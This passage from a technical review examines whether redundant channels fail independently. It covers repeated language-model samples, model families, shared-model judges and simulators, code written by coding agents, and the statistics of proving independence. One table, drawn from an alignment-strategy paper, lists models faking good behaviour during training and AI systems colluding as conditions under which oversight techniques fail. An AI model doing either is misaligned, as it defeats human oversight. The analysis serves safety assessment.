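The model's overall bias is μ, its additional error on that question is c_j, and u_jk is random variation between samples. Averaging N samples averages the random parts but leaves μ and c_j as they were. If A is the variance of c_j across questions and B is the variance of the random part, then

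mean squared error = μ² + A + B/N

For a typical model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so even unlimited samples could remove at most 9.4% of that variance. In practice, averaging 30 samples reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the samples had scattered around the true answer to each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

On any one question, the random parts of different samples were almost uncorrelated, so the samples were independent in the sense that Eckhardt and Lee assumed for separately written programs. They still failed together because the model's error varied from question to question.

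Majority voting over repeated samples from one model doesn't correct an error that the model makes most of the time. If a model chooses the wrong one of two answers to a question 70% of the time, one sample has a 30% chance of being right, but a majority of 11 samples has only about an 8% chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that repeated judgments by the same model were strongly correlated for seven models in every setting tested.

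Letting copies of a model discuss their answers can make a comparator less effective. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that debate in teams of five reduced the spread of answers by 93% but changed the variance of the question-level error by less than 1%. The copies came to agree without becoming much more accurate, so their errors no longer showed up as disagreement.

Combining different models works somewhat better than combining copies of one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three similarly accurate models. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models, and the mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate. In the estimation study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies.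 But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

### Whether models of one family fail more alike

Developers often choose models from different families to reduce shared errors, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). To compare families, they used probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The table gives average error correlations, including Bugaud's for vision-language models.

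| Measurement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, another type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, estimates | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Bugaud, questions about photographs | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Part of the conflict may come from the word "family", which covers both near-copies and models that share little besides a name. In the estimation study, being in the same family made no clear difference, but models of the same generation within a family had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for other pairs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what differences in overall skill would produce.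 The small remaining effect disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of close relatives, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. Recent shared ancestry is therefore a better warning sign of joint errors than a shared family name.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce joint failures, even where it lowered the correlation. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they did not. With the other type, the rate rose from 8.4% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. Gorbett and colleagues explain this with the formula for channels with unequal failure rates. The correlation term accounts for only about half of the joint failures, so a modest fall in ρ changes the total by about a percentage point, and using a less accurate second model can cancel that gain. Joint failure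 rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a pair's joint failure rate is far more informative than knowing which families its models come from.

### Hard questions, faulty answer keys and shared training

Models can fail on the same question because it is hard for all of them, because the answer key is wrong, or because they learned the same mistake. More diverse training would help only with the last cause.

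Models fail together partly because some inputs are difficult. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Correlations between pairs do not determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, if three models each fail on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and every pair fails together on 40, all three could fail together on 40 inputs or on none.

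The test format also affects the number of joint failures. When 79 science questions had multiple-choice answers, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, all the models failed on the same ten questions. Multiple-choice tests allow lucky guesses, so they can hide joint failures that would occur when a system has to produce its own answer.

Many shared errors, however, occur on questions that some models can answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity between models was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain why better models are more alike.

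When a test's answer key is wrong, models that give the correct answer are marked as failing together. Suppose 2% of a test's questions have wrong answers in the key, and two models answer all of those questions correctly. If each model fails independently on 8% of the other questions, the measured correlation between their failures is about 0.19. If each fails on only 1%, the correlation is about 0.66. The models therefore seem more alike as they improve, even though their real errors are still independent. This could explain some of the link between accuracy and similarity on the leaderboards, but probably not much of it, because those tests were still hard for the models.

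Some answer keys contain errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost five after editors corrected 211 labels in a test of word meanings. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors from two widely used tests, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, into later benchmarks, so one faulty key can affect several studies.

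Faulty answer keys are not the main explanation for shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of their 529 questions because the models agreed with one another but not with the key. The models were right on all four that had an independently checkable answer. Yet removing all 29 reduced the average shared error by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues also found correlated errors (ρ = 0.36 for one type of probe) on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", whose labels contain almost no mistakes.

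Test design can also create a false pattern. Ali found that Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it appeared to do well on questions whose correct answer was A. Moving the answer options to different letters revealed this bias.

The best argument that shared training causes joint errors is that some pairs of models share more errors than others. Hard questions and wrong answer keys affect every model that takes a test, so they cannot easily explain those differences. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Responses that share patterns compress better together, so the method detects similar writing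 habits even when the meanings differ.

Pairs of models that wrote less alike gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten groups of benchmark questions, even after adjustment for accuracy and the meaning of the text. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The writing prompts were unrelated to the benchmarks, so errors in the answer keys cannot have caused the similarity in writing. Shared training text, a shared base model or similar fine-tuning could have caused it, and the method does not distinguish between them.

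Spiro reports that human forecasters' average errors by topic before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors, as one would expect if the models had learned human biases from text, but the comparison covers only five topics. None of these studies changed a language model's training data while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence that shared training causes joint errors is circumstantial. The experiments on small vision networks provide more direct evidence, and in those, training on separate data lowered the error correlation by only about 0.1.

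### One base model as driver, simulator and judge

A company can also adapt one base model for several jobs in its safety process. Waymo has described a system in which a single foundation model underlies its driver, the simulator that tests the driver and the critic that evaluates its driving. A safety case may rely on the simulator and critic to find the driver's mistakes, although they are not redundant channels, since neither can drive the car. Mobileye's "teacher" network, which trains smaller networks for its products, raises a similar concern about shared errors.

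Testing exposes a weakness only if the simulator produces the situation and the judge recognises that the driver handled it badly, so neither can make up for the other's failure. If each succeeds 90% of the time regardless of the weakness, testing finds 81% of weaknesses. But suppose half of the weaknesses come from gaps in the base model, and the simulator and the judge each succeed only 20% of the time on those. Testing then finds 4% of that half and 81% of the other, or 42.5% overall. Most of the weaknesses it misses come from gaps in the base model, so more simulation with the same model may not reveal them.

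Studies of language models support the concern about judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the key, less accurate models scored too highly, especially those from the same developer. These results come from exam questions, so they cannot be used to estimate a driving critic's error rate. But a critic that has learned to misjudge safe gaps in the same way as the driver would approve the driver's mistake.

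Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims on which two models' written answers agreed were false, and the check gave lower bounds of 2% to 11% on the error rate. It can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently, such as rejecting the true claim and accepting the false one.

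Evidence from outside the base model would be stronger. A simulator can use simple geometry, rather than a learned judge, to determine whether two vehicles have collided. Recordings of real traffic can include situations that the simulator would not generate, although someone must still identify the driver's errors in them.

### Layered protections for general AI systems

Developers of general AI systems also hope that several imperfect protections will not all fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques for alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend:

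- human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training favours the outputs they prefer
- AI feedback, in which a model rates outputs according to written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and changes internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty
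- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one

They then judge whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. Their summary table and discussion differ on two techniques, so the last column below includes those cases.

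| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early to fake good behaviour | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | iterated amplification |
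| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | none |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | none |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | all except Scientist AI | none |

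Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training could all fail under the same five of these conditions, so combining them adds little protection against those five. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap partly to the techniques' common starting point, a model that has already learned most of its abilities in pretraining. Debate and representation engineering share only one clear weakness, the failure to carry good behaviour over to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining these two, but it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

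The table's comparison is based on informed judgments, not measured failures. A shared weakness can still matter a great deal because, like the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model, it makes joint failure more likely even if neither technique influences the other. The table doesn't give the chance that a condition arises or the chance that a technique then fails, so it can't show which overlaps are the most dangerous.

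## Whether program versions written by AI agents fail independently

Two channels that contain no neural networks can still fail together because related language models wrote their code. An assessor who examined only the finished programs would see conventional software. The same problem can affect a conventionally engineered guard or the tests if a model wrote them.

A single developer can now do N-version programming. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes building five versions of a drawing program alone, with AI assistance, in about 120 hours of evening work. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had already used language models to generate variants of an existing program and check that they were equivalent. But an equivalent variant repeats any mistake in the original's logic, so protecting against design faults requires new programs written from the specification.

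### The Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Each model wrote the missile-interceptor program once in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs.

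The specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the definition of failure were the same as in 1986. Twelve configurations did not produce the required program, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the acceptance tests. The other 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and a reference program supplied the correct answers.

Most of the programs were very good, and 27 never failed. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. For the 1986 programs, The Shape of Code calculates 1,255 joint failures, compared with 127 expected under independence.

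One bad program makes the excess over independence look smaller in 2026 (3.7-fold) than in 1986 (tenfold). It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 programs combined, so its failures would coincide with theirs about 85 times by chance. Without it, about 31 joint failures would be expected under independence, but there would still be at least 419, because the programs in each language had 419 joint failures among themselves.

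### One mistake in 18 programs

Most of the failures came from two of the specification's 15 launch conditions. Both depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

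The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different agents. The table covers the 21 programs that failed at least once.

| Pairs of programs | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|
| Same agent | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Different agents | 87 of 158 (55%) |
| Same language | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Different languages | 81 of 146 (55%) |

The published total of 121 pairs of programs with identical failures implies that 16 programs all failed on the same inputs. Those 16 make 120 pairs, two others that match each other make one more, and no other grouping of 21 programs gives 121. The voting results fit exactly if two further programs, including the worst one, also failed on the 419 inputs that the group got wrong, which would mean that 18 of the 48 programs shared those 419 failures.

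Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reports a rerun of the programs, with slightly different counts. Fourteen programs each gave 421 wrong outputs. When two of the 14, one from Claude Code and one from Codex, ran on five new sets of inputs, their counts differed by up to two, so their mistakes were probably similar but not identical. The Codex program's wrong outputs conflict with Ron and colleagues' statement that Codex was the only agent whose admitted programs never failed.

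Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity does explain a smaller group of failures, in which programs could measure an angle in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers under the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers. The circle mistake is better described as an error in geometry, since the condition depends only on whether the points fit. A clearer specification, such as one that named the smallest enclosing circle, might still have prevented it.

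### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a vote failed on 131. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful even though the failures are correlated.

The threefold gain depends heavily on the worst program, which accounts for 56% of all the failures of single programs. Without it, a single program would average 173 failures and a vote 123, and the gain would be only 1.4-fold.

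| Inputs | Average failures, one program | Average failures, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 inputs that 18 programs get wrong | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that were peculiar to one program, but only about a sixth of the shared ones. Of the 48 programs, 18 (37.5%) get the 419 inputs wrong. A three-program vote gets them wrong if at least two of its members do, which happens in 31% of the groups. With five programs, the figure would still be 27%. If the programs had failed independently, the average three-program vote would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131.

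A system that can stop safely whenever its channels disagree would benefit much more, because only 816 of the groups (4.7%) consist entirely of programs with the shared failures. In every other group, at least one program answers correctly on the 419 inputs, and the disagreement would stop the system.

These figures come from one specification, and each configuration produced only one program, so another run could give a different number of programs with the circle mistake. The specification is also about 40 years old, and some models' training data may have included it or discussions of its difficulties.

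### Twelve models and 224 problems

A broader experiment makes it less likely that the result holds for only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, used 224 problems from programming contests. For each problem, twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three styles of instruction. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, but none of the largest models available at the time.

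Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues screened the programs with three basic tests and discarded the ones that failed, about 41% of the total. Another 40% passed every test, and 19% passed the screening but failed a later test.

The overlap score for two programs' failures is 0 if they fail independently. With ten tests, the score is three times the failure correlation ρ, so the average score of 2.04 on ordinary tests corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7. If the three screening tests were taken from those ten, ρ would be about 0.8. This average covers only programs that failed at least one test. The overlap was greater on edge cases.

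To measure what this correlation costs, Nogueira and colleagues calculate redundancy effectiveness as follows:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_ind − R_single)

R_single is the share of individual programs that pass every test for their problem, and R_vote is the share of groups whose majority vote passes every test. R_ind is the share of groups whose majority vote would pass every test if the programs failed independently. It equals p^n, where p is the probability that a majority passes one test, calculated from each program's pass rate, and n is the number of tests.

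Suppose three programs each fail one test out of ten. None is fully correct, so R_single is 0. If failures were independent, a majority would pass any given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. If all three programs fail the same test, the majority vote also fails it, and the effectiveness is 0. If they fail three different tests, the vote passes all ten, and the effectiveness is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A value above 1 means that the failures overlap less than they would by chance.

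| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of instruction | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models to write the programs helps most, but even these mixed groups achieve less than half of the gain that independent failures would bring. The share of fully correct results rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The effectiveness figures imply that it would have risen to roughly 0.93 and 0.95 if the programs had failed independently.

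High effectiveness does not mean high reliability. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and the highest effectiveness (0.59 with three programs), but the most reliable pair was GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.97. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

The measure treats all the tests within a problem as equally hard, so part of the lost gain may come from tests that are hard for any programmer, and the rest from tendencies that the models share. Nogueira and colleagues looked for common causes by reading about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Programs that fail different tests can therefore share a fault,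 and may fail together on inputs outside the tests.

Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors on exam questions. The overlap score may account for part of this difference. If one program fails one test out of ten and another fails five, the score cannot exceed 1, even if the second program fails every test that the first one does. A strong model paired with a weak one therefore tends to score low.

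In the June 2026 discussion *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, safety engineers considered whether using different models would provide enough diversity. Thomas (2026) recalled that programmers with similar training make similar oversights, and hoped for more research before anyone claimed the technique was adequate for safety applications. Jones (2026) suggested combining models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and American ones. The contest results give little support to this idea. One of the most correlated pairs was an American model, Claude 3.0 Haiku, and a Chinese one, DeepSeek-Coder-v2, while both models in the least correlated pair were American.

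### Testers and reviewers built on the builder's model

Developers also use language models to test and review code written by the same model or another one. If the tester misinterprets the task in the same way as the model that wrote the code, it will accept the mistake as correct, as a driving critic can when it shares the driver's base model.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and asked the models for tests. When a model wrote its tests after the faulty code, in the same conversation, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. Models that had seen the code did not write fewer tests, and their tests did not cover less of the program. The tests often ran the faulty part of the program, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that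 the tests listed the wrong result as the expected one.

The same model wrote the tests in both conditions, so the difference shows the harm from seeing the code, not from sharing a model. A developer can avoid that harm by having the tests written first or in a new conversation. It is unknown whether a different model would have caught more of the remaining 75%. The experiment deliberately used hard-to-detect faults, so its low detection rates do not apply to faults in general.

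*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of shared blind spots. Models' programs passed tests the models had written more easily than official contest tests. The models' errors were also much more alike than people's, and tests built mainly from model-generated data often missed bugs in human code.

When tests tend to detect the same faults, adding more tests of the same kind raises the detection rate only up to a limit. If each test detects a fault with probability p, and r is the average correlation between the tests' detections, Ma and colleagues estimate that this limit is about 1 − (1−p)^(1/r). With p = 0.2 and r = 0.1, it is 89%. When they gave the model correct and incorrect programs written by people to learn from, the detection rate rose by about ten percentage points, to 91%.

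Using a different model as the reviewer helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5's programs passed 12.9 percentage points more often after GPT-5.5 reviewed them and 18.1 points more often after Claude Opus 4.7 did. But Claude's programs did significantly worse after GPT-5.5 reviewed them than with no review. A reviewer that changes the code can break a correct program, so its accuracy matters as well as its independence.

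*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The higher figure was still below what would be expected if the two reviewers missed errors independently. For code alone, a single review by the model that wrote it scored slightly higher than one by a different model.

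Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure the problem for any particular builder and checker:

coincident-failure ratio = (checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws) / (checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources)

One measure of independence is the rate at which a checker misses the builder's flaws, divided by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. Suppose 4% of a builder's programs are flawed, and a checker misses 50% of the builder's flaws but 20% of flaws from other sources. The ratio is 2.5. So 2% of the builder's programs are flawed and pass the check, compared with 0.8% if the failures were independent.

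Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw, and comparing checkers that use the builder's model with checkers that use other companies' models and with conventional tools such as program analysers. The comparison is essential because the builder's flaws may be harder to find than the others. If an unrelated checker also misses 50% of them, the ratio of 2.5 is not evidence of a shared blind spot. Ghanem says it is an untested hypothesis that builder, defender and tester fail together when they share a model.

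### Voting, choosing the best version and comparing versions

These experiments suggest that program versions written by AI agents do not fail independently, but that redundancy still helps. In both voting experiments, the vote did better than the average program. But it did not do better than the best model in the contest experiment, and it could not have improved on the 27 interceptor programs that never failed.

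A developer can use the best program only if they can identify it. All 48 interceptor programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, but a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing that many. About 7,200 random tests with known answers would have a 95% chance of exposing such a program. A developer with a trusted source of correct answers could run those tests and correct the mistake instead of relying on other versions to outvote it.

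A developer who doesn't know the correct outputs can still run several versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. In 72% of the possible groups of three interceptor programs, at least one program fails on the 419 inputs and at least one does not, so comparing their outputs on enough random inputs would expose the mistake. Hickey compared the five drawing programs this way. In two of them, turning a green colour's saturation down to zero and up again produced red, because the specification did not require the program to remember the original hue. Hickey found that most such gaps in the specification came to light as soon as there was a second version.

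## Whether independence can be shown by testing and survives retraining

Researchers have found correlated failures in vision networks, medical products, language models and programs written by coding agents. The developer of a new pair of channels may still hope that the two fail independently. If the developer could prove this, the pair would need far less testing.

### The saving in test data

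Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. They used German traffic deaths in 2019 to derive a lower bound of 250 million kilometres of driving per fatal accident caused by a human driver. At one frame every ten metres, that is 25 billion frames. Their best case multiplies this by 3 for 95% confidence, by 10 because the public will expect more of a machine, and by 2 because perception may use only half of the permitted risk, which gives 1.5 trillion frames.

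Two independent channels would each have to meet only the square root of the target failure rate. The developer would have to show at most one failure in about 70,000 kilometres for each channel, instead of at most one in 5 billion kilometres for the whole system. The table uses the published best-case labelling cost of €0.775 a frame.

| System | Frames to label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested as a whole | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
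| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels with ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Three channels with correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion | €4 billion |

The first sum is about a third of Germany's 2019 economic output, and a large carmaker could easily afford the second. A correlation of 0.01 limits the gain from a second channel to about a hundredfold. The saving in test data is smaller, about fortyfold, because each channel needs its own test set and a stricter confidence level.

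In these figures, each kilometre is one trial, so two failures count as joint if they happen in the same kilometre. If they had to happen in the same frame, two independent channels would need only about 5 million frames. The value of independence therefore depends on how long a failure lasts, as it did in Mobileye's multiplication of hours.

### The data needed to prove a low correlation

A developer can make this saving only if they know that ρ is low enough. For two channels, ρ must be no larger than roughly √P, where P is the maximum failure probability allowed for the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data would be needed to show this in the most favourable case, where the true and measured correlations are both zero.

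A correlation measured over N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N. To be 95% confident that ρ is below √P, the developer needs

1.645/√N ≤ √P, and therefore N ≥ 2.7/P

Testing the whole system directly takes about 3/P trials without a failure, where P is the target failure probability. Showing that the correlation between failures is low enough takes almost the same number of trials, because the permitted correlation is the square root of P and the precision of the estimate improves only with the square root of the amount of data. In the German example, proving the correlation would take 1.35 trillion frames, so almost none of the reduction in testing remains.

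The standard error is a rough guide here because independent channels would fail together only about three times in all that data. Counting failures directly avoids the approximation and leads to the same conclusion.

### Counting one channel's failures

The probability of a joint failure is the probability that the first channel fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails when the first has. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the developer wants to claim a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸. The second channel must then fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the first channel's failures. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failures of the first channel, none of them shared by the second. The first channel would need about 3 × 10⁸ demands to fail that often, which is as many as it would take to support the 10⁻⁸ claim directly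 by testing both channels together and seeing no joint failure.

Even an independent pair would probably fail this test, because it would average three joint failures in 3 × 10⁸ demands and have only a 5% chance of none.

Smaller claims are feasible.

| First channel's failures, none shared | Demands needed | Gain from the second channel (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300,000 | 10-fold |
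| 300 | 3 million | 100-fold |
| 3,000 | 30 million | 1,000-fold |
| 30,000 | 300 million | 10,000-fold |

One shared failure among the 30 would reduce the supported gain from tenfold to about sevenfold. Counting shared failures also reveals strong dependence quickly. In Huhtanen and colleagues' comparison of fracture detectors, RBfracture missed 33 of the 44 injuries that BoneView missed, which rules out even a twofold gain. A tenfold gain is a concrete way to interpret the "modest confidence" in independence that Bloomfield and Rushby consider achievable.

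A developer who already has a log of the first channel's failures can run the second channel on those inputs without new road tests. How reliable the result is depends on how the failures got into the log. If engineers found them by looking for disagreements between the two channels, the log omits errors that both channels make identically, and the second channel looks far better than it is.

Butler and Finelli of NASA had made the general argument about hand-written programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their example, a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely produce no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour for a voting system of three programs, when the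 true rate is about 10⁻⁷. Counting how many of one program's failures were shared by another would have prevented the mistake. Each program would fail only about nine times in that century, and nine failures with none shared support a gain from redundancy of less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether a mathematical model could replace the missing data by calculating joint failures from quantities easier to measure. Checking such a model on very reliable systems would take even more testing than testing the system itself. They concluded that experiments can refute a model of joint failures but never confirm one at such low failure rates. The same limit applies to the correlations measured on small vision networks.

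### When test inputs differ from operation

All these calculations assume that the test demands are a random sample of those the system will face in service. Bloomfield and Rushby say this assumption is very hard to satisfy, even for a target of one failure in 1,000. The testers must know how often each situation occurs, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. They must also show that nothing changes over time, for instance through software updates. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that testing weakly correlated channels is workable when conditions vary with time and place.

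A difference between test and service conditions can matter little for one channel but a great deal for the pair. Suppose the second channel shares 2% of the first channel's failures on clear roads and 60% in snow. If snow accounts for 1% of the first channel's failures during testing, the second channel shares 2.6% of them overall, and the developer has a 46% chance of seeing no shared failure among 30 first-channel failures. If snow accounts for 20% of the first channel's failures in service, the shared proportion rises to 13.6%, and the pair falls short of the tenfold gain that the test seemed to support.

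Developers can guard against a change in the mix of conditions by testing each condition separately. If the second channel shares at most 10% of the first channel's failures in every condition, the gain is at least tenfold whatever the mix. With ten conditions, showing this with 95% confidence for all ten together takes about 50 first-channel failures in each, or 500 in total, with none shared by the second channel. Deliberately recording in snow or at night makes those failures quicker to collect. The method doesn't protect against conditions that developers failed to list.

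Wrong labels cause a different error. If a network related to both channels labels the test recordings, it may miss the same pedestrian they miss, and the test will then count a joint failure as a joint success.

### Conservative statistical bounds

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". It then gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those statements. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed a version for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety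 and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, applied this kind of reasoning to two channels. Engineers sometimes estimate each channel's failure rate cautiously and multiply the results, hoping that the caution makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo formalized this using the assessor's belief that the pair is "not worse than independence".

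A simplified calculation shows how much that belief matters. Suppose each channel is known to fail once in 10,000 demands. If the pair is no worse than independent, both channels fail together at most once in 100 million demands. If it is worse, they could fail together as often as once in 10,000. The table gives the highest probability of a joint failure on the next demand consistent with the assessor's belief.

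| Belief that the pair is no worse than independent | Before testing | After 300,000 demands without a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99% | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Before testing, the result depends almost entirely on how much the assessor doubts that the channels are independent, so multiplying two cautious estimates is unsafe without strong grounds for believing in independence. A feasible test improves the result by a factor of about 50 to 70, but the final figure still differs 40-fold between an assessor who is 50% sure of independence and one who is 99% sure. The measurements on learned components give little reason to be even 50% sure, except perhaps for channels with different sensors, where there is a physical argument for independence.

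The method also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but after one failure, a coarse log can leave the assessor more confident than the full facts would justify.

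In one of Salako and Muhammad's cases, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor is very accurate, but has not ruled out that an accurate monitor would almost never raise a false alarm. If the log records the failure as a false alarm, the most sceptical reading is that the monitor is not accurate, and the assessor's guaranteed confidence drops to zero. If the log records only that one failure occurred, that reading no longer applies, although the monitor behaved identically. Salako and Muhammad therefore warn that even a conservative analysis of coarse data can be dangerously optimistic. Logs for redundant channels should record each channel's own output and type of error, because a log of the combined decision omits every failure that the other channel covered.

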